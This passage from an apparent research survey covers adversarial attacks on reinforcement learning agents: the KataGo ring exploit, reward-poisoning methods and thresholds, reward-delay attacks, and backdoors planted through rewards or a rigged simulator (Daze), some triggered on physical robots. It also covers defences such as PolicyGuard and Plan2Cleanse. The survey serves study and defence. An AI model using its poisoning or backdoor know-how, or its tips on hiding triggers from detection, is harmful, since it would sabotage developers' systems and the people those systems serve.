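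Training this attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. That is a lot for an individual, but it did not produce a strong Go player. The attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

Wang and colleagues contrast their method with another attack on KataGo, by Lan and colleagues, which adds two stones to the board. Wang and colleagues consider the two-stone attack unrealistic, because an attacker who could place an opponent's stones could make the opponent play the worst possible move.

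### From one program to others, and to people

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy by hand. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run, playing under normal conditions on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The same method also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 search visits per move.

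The trained attacker itself transferred less well. Without any practice against them, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, and these opponents often played differently. The attacker loses to amateurs, so even these few wins are hard to explain unless the programs share KataGo's weakness. People have since used the ring strategy to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

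FineArt is the most important example because its code is not public. An attacker can find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one without access to the closed program's weights, network outputs or training. A person who has learned the strategy only needs to be able to play against the closed program.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring was already forming. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo made only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 chip-days, about half as many as its original training took. Still using a ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move.

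Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence on later networks and tried two more. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it reached the level of top human players with enough search.

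New attackers beat every version. The table combines their results with the earlier one and with figures from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*:

| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
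| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to capture one stone in return, but that move would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo's network has an input that marks such moves as illegal, so the mistake is hard to explain.

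The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won almost no games at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the original KataGo nearly every time. But it had used less than 5% of the computing used to train its target, and the ninth-round attacker had used 26%. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many attacks it could train against.

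Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, then lost to an attack that used a slightly different ring of stones. Further training had likewise protected Gleave and colleagues' robots against one attacker but not the next. Using a transformer didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against itself and may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

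### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

A mixture of the two network types looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and trained it on a million games between strong human players. They played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of games against an ordinary network and 24% against the mixed one.

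This is a real improvement in judging rings, since neither network was specially trained against them. But the mixed network might still lose to an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's May 2023 network did even better against the original attacker, and a retrained attacker soon beat that network.

KataGo released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against trained attackers.

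In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Shin had a two-stone advantage and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes how Shin won the second game by playing solidly and protecting a lead worth about 17 points, which is good Go rather than an exploit. The gap between the two stones Shin received and the nine Pelrine gave away is striking, although the conditions differed too much for a fair comparison.

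### What the rules of Go reveal

The Go attack supports the claim that an attacker can mislead a deployed agent without access to its reward function. The attacker never read or altered KataGo's reward and changed KataGo's inputs only by making legal moves.

The attack on KataGo is a weaker test of what an attacker must know than it looks. KataGo trained to win, and Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore reconstruct nearly all of KataGo's reward function and reverse its sign, so Wang and colleagues didn't need to intercept the reward. They also built their attacker on KataGo's own training methods.

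The attackers in the robot games had slightly less reward information. Early in training, the victims had received extra rewards at every step, which the attackers did not get. The attackers still knew exactly what counted as a win.

In many other settings an outsider can't infer the agent's goal. A trading program might be designed to make a profit, reduce risk or sell a large holding quietly, and the same losing trade could fail the first goal but serve the third. An attacker who only wants to make money from the program can train on their own profit, much as the Pong attackers trained on hits in the middle of the line. But an attacker who wants to do the program as much harm as possible has to guess its goal.

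*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand attacks, separates these two aims. Its attacker maximises

V_adv − V_m

where V_adv is the expected total of a reward for making the robot fail in an unsafe way, and V_m is the robot's own expected reward for moving as intended. An outsider who could recognise an unsafe failure could train on the first term alone. The second requires the robot's reward or a good estimate of it. The robot's developers have that reward, but someone who meets the robot in the street does not.

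It is also harder to tell whether an attack has misled the agent when the task depends on cooperation, as driving does. A perfect Go player can't be tricked into a worse result than the rules guarantee, so KataGo's losses from winning positions must involve mistakes. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving because even the best possible driving policy may be open to exploitation. For example, a car parked across both lanes will delay any self-driving car behind it, however good that car's policy is.

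## Poisoning the reward while an agent learns

An agent in training can also be attacked through its rewards, because they determine which policy it learns. In reward poisoning, the attacker changes each reward r to r + δ before the learning algorithm receives it. The agent then learns to maximise the total of the altered rewards, and the attacker chooses each δ so that the policy the attacker wants earns the highest total.

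### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 0, so the agent normally learns to choose A. An attacker wants the agent to choose B but can't change any reward by more than Δ, perhaps because the developers would notice a larger change.

The attacker can at most lower A's reward from 1 to 1 − Δ and raise B's from 0 to Δ, which shifts the gap between them by 2Δ. B appears better only when Δ exceeds 0.5. With Δ = 0.6, the agent sees a reward of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and learns to choose B. With Δ = 0.4, it sees 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and keeps choosing A however long the attack lasts.

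The attacker could also leave B alone and subtract Δ whenever the agent chooses A. Δ must then be above 1, twice as much as before, but once the agent has switched to B, the attacker has almost no rewards left to alter. Several of the attacks below do this to keep their total changes small.

### Thresholds when actions have later consequences

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked out thresholds for Q-learning agents in environments with many states. An action's Q-value includes later rewards, so false rewards add up. An attacker who adds Δ to every reward from now on raises a Q-value by

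Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

and can lower another by the same amount. Let g be the largest gap in Q-value between the best action and the attacker's preferred one, over all the states where the attacker has a preference. No attack can close that gap if

Δ < (1 − γ)g/2

An attack is certain to be possible if

Δ > (1 + γ)g/2

To prove the second result, Zhang and colleagues write down the Q-values the attacker wants the agent to learn, with those of the preferred actions raised by Δ/(1 + γ) and the others lowered by the same amount. They then work backwards to the rewards that would produce those values. The change to each reward combines the change in its own Q-value with γ times the change in the next state's, and is at most Δ in size.

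With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts and both thresholds equal g/2, which is 0.5 in the example. With γ = 0.9 and g = 1, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95, and the theory doesn't settle what happens when Δ is between them. The actual threshold can lie well inside that range. For instance, if both actions in the example lead back to the same state, an attacker who makes a fixed change to each reward still needs a Δ above 0.5.

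Zhang and colleagues tried this on a row of five positions, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants an agent at the left-hand end to keep walking into the wall. The thresholds for Δ were 0.0069 and 0.132, but attacks with Δ = 0.1 also worked, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

### Waiting for the agent or leading it

A non-adaptive attack fixes its false rewards in advance, so each change depends only on the state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attack's changes also depend on what the agent has learned so far. On the row of five positions, a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 left the agent off target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps, while an adaptive attack with Δ = 1 left it off target for about 30. Raising the limit Δ did little for the non-adaptive attacks, and at Δ = 0.1 the adaptive attacks lost their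 advantage.

The non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to come across the false rewards. The agents in these tests acted at random 10% of the time, so with two actions to choose from, they took the one their policy didn't favor 5% of the time. If an agent's current policy leads away from the state the attacker cares about, it may get there only through a run of such moves. The probability of ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The waiting time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

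The adaptive attacker uses rewards to lead the agent to the most distant target state, teaches it the chosen action there, and moves on to the next target without disturbing what the agent has already learned. In grid-like environments, the time this takes grows no faster than the square of the number of states. That guarantee requires a large Δ, and it requires few target states because the time still grows exponentially with their number. In rows of 3 to 12 positions, the time for the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with the row's length, while the time for the adaptive attacks grew in proportion to it.

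The adaptive attack is faster, but the attacker must know the environment and the learning algorithm, and must read the agent's table of Q-values at every step.

### Altering a stored dataset

Ma and colleagues attacked agents that learn from a stored dataset instead of acting for themselves. They proved that altered rewards can teach these agents any policy. The proof has no lower threshold because it sets no limit on the size of the changes. In their smallest example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in its current state and 0 for moving to the other state. The dataset has four records, one for each action in each state. Swapping the rewards makes the agent move at every step.

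Attacks on larger datasets can work with much smaller changes. With 400 records of a simulated vehicle, the attack changed the rewards by about 0.6% of their overall size, measured as vector length, and sent the vehicle to a different destination.

An attacker with a stored dataset can plan the whole attack before training begins, while a live attacker has to decide on each reward as it arrives. But a live attacker can steer the agent away from good behaviour, so that it never discovers the high rewards that behaviour earns. Changing the rewards in a dataset leaves its examples of good behaviour in place. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) stress this difficulty in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, because modern algorithms for stored data stay close to the behaviour recorded in it. For example, if every record shows competent driving, false rewards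 may not be enough to make the agent drive badly.

The attacker looks for good and bad policies that the dataset covers, then changes the rewards so that the good ones look bad and vice versa. They don't know the learning algorithm and never see the training. The attack worked in most of the tests on standard datasets, and did much more damage than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards, which is the usual way to test defences.

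### Unknown learners in unknown environments

Attackers of live training now also need much less knowledge than they once did. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who initially knows neither the environment's rewards and transitions nor the learning algorithm. A series of agents learns the same task, and the attacker uses the first few to explore. It replaces their rewards with 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, so that no action is better than any other on average. An efficient learner can't rule out an action without trying it, so these agents explore the whole environment while the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

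The attacker then works out which environments fit the records and calculates penalties that would make the target policy best in all of them. Later agents receive these penalties whenever they depart from the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that, with enough agents and long enough training, the average cost per step approaches zero, as it does for an attacker who knew everything from the start. The proof covers agents that learn efficiently in environments with a finite number of states.

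Deep reinforcement learning usually has far too many states for such calculations. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use simpler rules. One penalises a randomly chosen action in each state. In a maze, that action will probably be the correct turn at some junction, and an agent that learns to avoid it never gets out. Another penalises every action except a randomly chosen one, so the agent learns to behave more or less at random.

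They tested the rules on eight control tasks with six learning algorithms, altering between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. In most cases, at least one rule greatly reduced the performance of the best policy the agent learned, though both failed against one algorithm on Lunar Lander. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random moments usually did little. In the two-action example, this would change the average rewards for A and B equally, so A would stay ahead.

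Those rules make an agent bad at its task without controlling what it does instead. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, teach a particular policy. At each step, the attacker subtracts

Δ · d(a, a†)

where a† is the action the attacker wants and d is the distance between the two actions, from 0 to 1. An agent that obeys loses nothing. With Δ = 3 on Mountain Car, a task about driving an underpowered car up a hill, and Δ = 50 on HalfCheetah, the agents came to choose actions close to the target for most of their training. When Δ was too small, they behaved almost as if there were no attack.

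The attacker doesn't need to know r to subtract a penalty from it, only roughly how large the rewards are, so that the penalty is big enough. The table shows what each attack on training requires:

| Attack | Knows the environment | Knows the learner | Uses the true rewards | Changes the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | estimates it from the dataset | yes | yes | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes, including its Q-values | yes | yes |
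| Rakhsha and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | no | no | only their rough size | yes |
| Xu and Singh | no | no | only their rough size | yes |

Xu and Singh's attacker has to change the rewards an agent learns from, but hardly needs to read them. In SA-RL, the attacker leaves the rewards alone and misleads a trained robot through its sensors, but has to read the robot's rewards to do so.

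Some recent attacks assume a more capable attacker. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, let the attacker change the environment's transitions as well as its rewards, without assuming that the attacker knows the environment. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, assumes an attacker who knows both the environment and the learning algorithm, and who reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well.

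Who can alter the rewards depends on where they come from. A robot's developers may compute them in private code, but a recommender system may take them from clicks and ratings, which any user can supply. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a similar attack on recorded human preferences. An attacker can also alter rewards to plant a backdoor, as in *SleeperNets* (2024).

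### True rewards at the wrong time

An attacker who can't change a reward's value may still be able to change when it arrives. Suppose the agent in the two-action example tries A, B, A, B and earns 1, 0, 1, 0. If every reward arrives one step late, the agent receives A's 1 after choosing B and B's 0 after choosing A, so B looks like the better action.

In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) imagine a car that computes its own rewards from camera and position data while it learns to stay in its lane. The attacker has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each program runs, and can delay the reward calculation. The attacker can also read the learner's memory but can't write to it.

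The experiments used Pong and Breakout, with rewards delayed by up to eight steps. Agents trained under attack scored close to −21 on Pong and close to 0 on Breakout. Releasing stored rewards at random worked about as well as a carefully planned attack, so an attacker who only wants to ruin the training doesn't need to read the learner's memory. Agents that already played well also lost their skill when their training continued under attack.

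Teaching a particular behaviour was harder. The attacker wanted the paddle to stay still in situations where a good player would move it. The planned attack and a simple rule both clearly beat random and fixed delays. The rule releases the largest stored reward when the learner favours staying still and the smallest when it doesn't.

An obvious defence is to time-stamp every reward and reject any that arrive out of order. The attacker can then only delay or drop rewards, but this still held the Pong agent's score to about −20. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the learner needs each reward at the right moment, which may require hardware support. The attack is a weaker form of write access, since the attacker can't invent a reward but can still decide which one the learner attaches to each action.

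### Policies that resist, and other defences

Some target policies are hard to teach even to a learner with no defences. Suppose a motor has low, medium and high settings, and the learner assumes that reward rises or falls in a straight line with power. It will always rate medium halfway between low and high, so no false rewards can make medium look better than both.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* turns this idea into a test for environments where rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features. The test leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged and checks whether some choice of the other rewards that still fits the features would make those actions best by a clear margin. If so, the attacker can succeed with total changes to the rewards that grow more slowly than the length of training. Otherwise, the total changes must grow as fast as the length of training. For a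 simple table of states and actions, the test gives the same upper threshold that Zhang and colleagues found.

The researchers tried it on Mountain Car, HalfCheetah and Pendulum, with targets such as making HalfCheetah run backwards. They first had a neural network learn linear features for each task, then ran attacks on 100 versions that the test rated vulnerable and 100 that it rated robust. The attacker reached the goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. But the same task could be rated vulnerable or robust, because the learned features varied from run to run. A robust rating therefore applies only to one representation of a task and one target policy, not to the task in general.

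Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin, since both of their thresholds rise with g. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin, but it would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same. A limit that depends on what looks suspicious would probably grow with the rewards.

For agents trained on stored data, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a minimum expected reward even if an attacker has poisoned a given share of the data. The experiments included shares of 10% and 20%. Under actual attacks, the agents earned much more than the guaranteed minimum, as expected for a worst-case figure. Such a guarantee is more useful than showing that an agent survives a few known attacks. In 2022, for example, Xu and colleagues warned that one robust algorithm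 for deep reinforcement learning had been tested only against flipped rewards, which they found to be a weak attack.

### Why an attacker might take the trouble

It is harder to gain the ability to change rewards during training than to send a traffic signal false reports from the roadside, but the damage lasts longer. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that misleading a finished agent does harm only while the attack continues. The traffic signal goes back to normal once the false reports stop, whereas a controller trained on false rewards would keep misjudging the junction even with nobody interfering.

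The effect can outlast the attack even while training continues. Xu and Singh limited the total change their attacker could make, and after it reached the limit, the agents still mostly chose the target actions. They rarely tried anything else, so they were slow to discover that other actions earned more reward. A cruder attack, which also rewarded the target actions, reached the limit early and had much less effect. Enough training on true rewards can therefore undo the damage, but if developers freeze the policy before then, the effects of the attack remain in it.

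Developers copy trained policies. If a company trains one driving policy and installs it in 10,000 cars, an attacker who poisons the training affects all 10,000, while an attacker who feeds false readings to the finished policy has to reach each car separately.

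## Backdoors planted through a simulator

A policy trained on false rewards usually behaves badly from the start, and a developer who tests it before release may notice. A backdoor is harder to catch because the agent does its job well until the trigger appears. The agent then takes the target action, which the attacker chose in advance.

An attacker can show the trigger to a deployed agent without access to the reward, because this changes only the agent's input. For example, the attacker could hang an object in front of a robot's camera. Planting the backdoor during training is harder, because the agent has to link the trigger with the target action and still learn its task. Most methods have planted the backdoor partly by altering rewards.

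### Planting a backdoor with false rewards

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of an Atari screen. Whenever the patch appeared during training, the attacker's software replaced the reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, could be enough.

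In the weaker version of TrojDRL, the attacker supplies the training environment and changes only observations and rewards. In the stronger version, the attacker is a company that trains agents for others and can also override the agent's actions. Both versions discard the true reward, so the attacker must be able to set rewards but has little need to see the original values.

Fixed false rewards of +1 and −1 aren't always large enough. Suppose one action ends the episode with no reward, while another leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, those later rewards are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. An attacker who wants the agent to end the episode would need a false reward above +49.5 for the first action and below −49.5 for the second.

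The attack in *SleeperNets* instead calculates the poisoned rewards after each episode ends. The attacker has broken into the training machine, and their software estimates how much reward followed each poisoned step and subtracts it from that step's reward. In the example, the better action gets a reward of −99, which cancels the 99 that follows, and the target action gets 1.

A reward of −99 is easy to spot in a task where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would remove most of the attack. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), who had also developed SleeperNets, therefore looked for an attack that keeps rewards within their normal limits.

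Their new attack, Q-Incept, falsifies the agent's record of its own actions. The attacker reads each finished episode, including the rewards, and uses a separate Q-network to find steps where the agent acted well. At those steps, the software adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the stored action to the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action led to a good result. The attacker also raises or lowers the stored reward, but keeps it within the range of values that have already occurred. In the example, the target action now appears to earn 1 + 99 = 100, against 99 for the other action.

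Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks while keeping all false rewards within the normal range. On Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, Q-Incept produced the target action on 100% of triggered frames, SleeperNets on 0% and TrojDRL on 4%. On a task about defending a computer network, the rates were 93%, 0.1% and 6%. Q-Incept's rate on the network task fell below 5% when it didn't alter the stored actions, so changing the rewards contributed little by itself. All three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on Breakout, where the target action was to stand still and a short pause rarely does harm.

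### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Q-Incept still needs to read and write rewards. In their 2026 work on untrusted simulators, Rathbun and colleagues took away both. Their attacker writes a simulator and releases it for others to use, while each developer computes the rewards privately. The attack, called Daze, is a layer of software between the agent and the simulated physics:

1. On most steps, the software passes the agent's action to the physics and returns the next observation. With a small probability β, it adds the trigger to that observation.
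2. If the agent responds with the target action, or something close to it, the software doesn't carry the action out. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the agent continues from where it was.
3. If the agent does anything else, the software discards its choice and feeds random actions to the physics for several steps. These observations carry a different mark. For robots, the spell lasts longer the further the agent's action was from the target.

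The agent learns from the developer's own reward function. When random actions make a walking robot stumble, the function correctly gives a low reward, and the agent learns to avoid whatever led to the stumble.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step when it acts sensibly and 0 per step when its actions are random. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a long run of sensible steps has a discounted return of 100. If the agent obeys the trigger, it earns nothing for one step, in which nothing moves, so its return is 0.99 × 100 = 99. If it disobeys and spends eight steps acting at random, its return is 0.99⁸ × 100, or about 92.3. Obeying therefore increases the return by about 6.7, although every reward is genuine.

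If the random spell lasted only one step, both choices would be worth 99 and the agent would have no reason to obey. In tests on Hopper, the agent obeyed the trigger 40% of the time with the shortest spells and 92% of the time with spells eight times as long.

### What the theorems guarantee

Daze relies on random behaviour being worse than sensible behaviour. To make this precise, Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state,

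V(s) > the average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

The right-hand side is the value of taking one random action and then returning to the policy. They assume that for any policy that isn't reasonable, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state.

This rules out some ordinary situations, such as a junction with two equally short paths to the goal, where a random choice does no harm. The attack should usually still work there, because the agent acts randomly for several steps and will probably reach a state where the choice matters. It would fail in a task where the agent's actions make no difference, but there would be no reason to train an agent for such a task.

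Under this assumption, the first theorem guarantees that every optimal policy in the rigged simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. The second guarantees that such a policy is also optimal in the original task when there is no trigger. A developer who trained the agent perfectly would therefore get an agent that performs optimally without the trigger but has a working backdoor.

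Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the theorems don't establish how often the attack will succeed in practice. They also require that the trigger never occurs naturally in the task.

### Tests on simulated robots and Atari games

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks and two robot tasks of their own, adding the trigger to 1% of training steps. An attack succeeds if every part of the agent's action is within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows success rates in simulation:

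| Attack | Alters rewards | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Intersection | Waiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | no | 92.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| TrojDRL, adapted | yes | 20.3% | 25.6% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 5.4% |
| SleeperNets, adapted | yes | 3.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 74.5% |

The backdoor did little harm to performance on the MuJoCo tasks when the trigger was absent. The poisoned HalfCheetah agent scored 1,628, compared with 1,736 for a clean one, and the poisoned Hopper and Reacher agents did slightly better than clean ones.

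The comparison with the other attacks deserves less weight. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were made for agents that choose from a list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to robots by tying the false reward to the distance between the agent's action and the target. An attacker who can set any reward should do better than 0% on Reacher, so that result probably comes from the adaptation. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that these attacks may need a new design for such tasks.

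Daze also interfered with more of the training than the other attacks did, because its random spells took up 0.2% to 2.3% of all steps, depending on the task, on top of the triggered steps. Rathbun and colleagues found, though, that raising the poisoning rate didn't help the other attacks. In the MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra number attached to the observation, which is much easier for an agent to recognise than an object in a camera image.

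The comparison on Atari games is fairer because the other attacks needed no adaptation. With the trigger on 0.3% of steps, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in all four games and Q-Incept at least 99.2% of the time. Daze ranged from 97.6% to 99.9%, and TrojDRL from 88.2% to 98.6%. Attacks with full control of the rewards therefore beat Daze by at most 2.4 percentage points. TrojDRL and SleeperNets used false rewards based on a constant of 5, well outside the games' normal range. Clipping the rewards would have weakened both attacks but not Daze, which changes no rewards.

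The attacker doesn't need to know the training algorithm. Daze reached at least 99.5% success on the MuJoCo tasks against agents trained with TD3, another common algorithm for robots. It was less reliable against a DQN agent on Breakout, with 74% success at the 0.3% rate and 90% at 1%.

### A foam cross in front of a camera

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned policies from simulation to physical robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator varied the trigger's size and position slightly so that the robots would recognise it in a real room.

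A small wheeled Turtlebot had learned to wait at a crossing until another robot passed. When it saw the foam, it drove forward and hit the other robot. A larger Fetch robot had learned to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The foam made it spin left, hit a wall and drop the ball.

According to Rathbun and colleagues, these are the first reinforcement learning backdoors triggered on physical robots. The evidence is videos and speed measurements from a couple of runs per robot, so it shows that the attack can work outside a simulator but not how often. They also built the simulated and real rooms to look nearly identical.

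The attacker could plant these backdoors without access to the reward function, but had to know which action would cause a crash. Driving forward, for example, is dangerous at a crossing but harmless on an empty road. An attacker who releases a general-purpose simulator won't know what each user's robot is for, and may have to settle for an action that is bad in most situations, such as one that makes a walking robot fall over.

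### Changing only what the learner observes

Daze lowers a disobedient agent's rewards by controlling what happens in the simulator rather than changing the reward function. Two earlier attacks interfered with training without controlling the simulator.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN agent while it was learning Pong. Their attacker could change the pixels but not the score. The attack works because Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards

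r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next observation and the maximum is over all actions a′. Only r comes from the reward function. The agent works out the rest from s′, so an attacker who alters that observation changes what the agent learns without altering r.

The attacker first trains a policy for the behaviour they want, then builds a replica of the agent's network. At each step, the attacker's software perturbs the next frame so that the replica gives its highest value to the attacker's preferred action, relying on the perturbation to have the same effect on the real network. The replica learns from the same rewards as the agent, so this attacker reads the rewards without changing them. Behzadan and Munir add that an attacker who didn't know the reward function could estimate it from the agent's behaviour.

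*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) restricts the attacker much further. The attacker can add a few numbers to the agent's observation but can't hide or change the real ones, and can't see the agent's actions or weights. The added numbers depend only on the current state and don't affect the task or its rewards. Someone who rents a billboard along a road where a company records driving data has roughly this kind of influence.

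Lu and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps a separate table entry for every observation is immune to the messages. Each state always comes with the same message, so the message only relabels the entry. They also prove that if an agent's algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, the messages can't prevent it from doing so, though they may slow it down. Neural networks lack this protection because learning about one observation changes the network's response to others.

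Some of the messages stopped agents from learning a task properly. Others planted a backdoor in a simulated robot arm that had learned to reach for a blue circle. After training, the attacker could send different messages that steered the arm to a yellow circle instead.

To find suitable messages for a pole-balancing task, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million practice agents from scratch, adjusting the messages after each batch according to how well they had worked. The practice agents learn from the task's reward, so the attacker needs a copy of the task that includes the reward, even though the attack does not change the real agent's reward.

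| Attack on training | What the attacker changes | Reads rewards | Alters rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | observations, sometimes actions | hardly | yes |
| SleeperNets | observations | yes | yes |
| Q-Incept | observations and recorded actions | yes | yes, within the normal range |
| Behzadan and Munir | observations | yes | no |
| Lu and colleagues | extra numbers in the observation | in rehearsal | no |
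| Daze | observations and the effects of actions | no | no |

The last three attacks show that an attack on training doesn't have to alter the reward, and Daze shows that the attacker doesn't need to read it either. The attacker must still change something the agent learns from, and in Daze the punishment works only because it is reflected in the developer's reward.

### Defences from 2026

A developer who checks every reward will not detect Daze, because the rewards are correct. The developer could in principle see the random actions, but developers often add random disturbances to a simulator to prepare robots for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide both the trigger and the random actions among these disturbances. They recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, but admit that inspection may miss something.

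Other defences look for the backdoor in the finished agent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records 20,000 episodes of the agent behaving normally and fits them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. While the agent is in use, the defence checks each observation and action against this model. High uncertainty means the behaviour is unlike anything in the recordings and may be caused by a backdoor. The defence needs neither the agent's weights nor any knowledge of the trigger.

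Guo and Huang measure the defence's success by how often a triggered step gets a higher uncertainty score than a normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.856 on three Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors and 0.859 on four two-player games where an opponent's movements were the trigger. An attacker who knew about the defence had to poison over 40% of the training data for a backdoor to work, and the agent then played noticeably worse.

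PolicyGuard also detected Q-Incept, but with many false alarms. On Pong, it caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. If the trigger appeared on one step in a thousand, there would be about 130 false alarms for every triggered step caught, and a robot that stopped at each alarm would stop about once every ten steps.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger before it appears. The program tries sequences of opponent moves, or patches on a screen, and concentrates on those that reduce the agent's reward. Once the agent is in use, the program checks for inputs similar to the triggers it found. When one appears, it simulates several short futures and replaces the agent's action with the action that led to the best result.

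In a two-player running game with humanoid robots, the search found a working trigger in 99.7% of trials, compared with 60.9% for an earlier method. With four-legged robots, it succeeded in 94.6%. It is less reliable when a backdoor rarely responds to its trigger. In the hardest test, on a simulated mobile phone network, it found a working trigger in 73.5% of trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers.

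A search for moves that make an agent fail might also find ordinary weaknesses, such as the failure of Gleave and colleagues' runner to get past a collapsed blocker. Chen and colleagues checked for this by running the search on clean agents, and it found no triggers. Replacing the agent's actions raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably came from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. Each replacement takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

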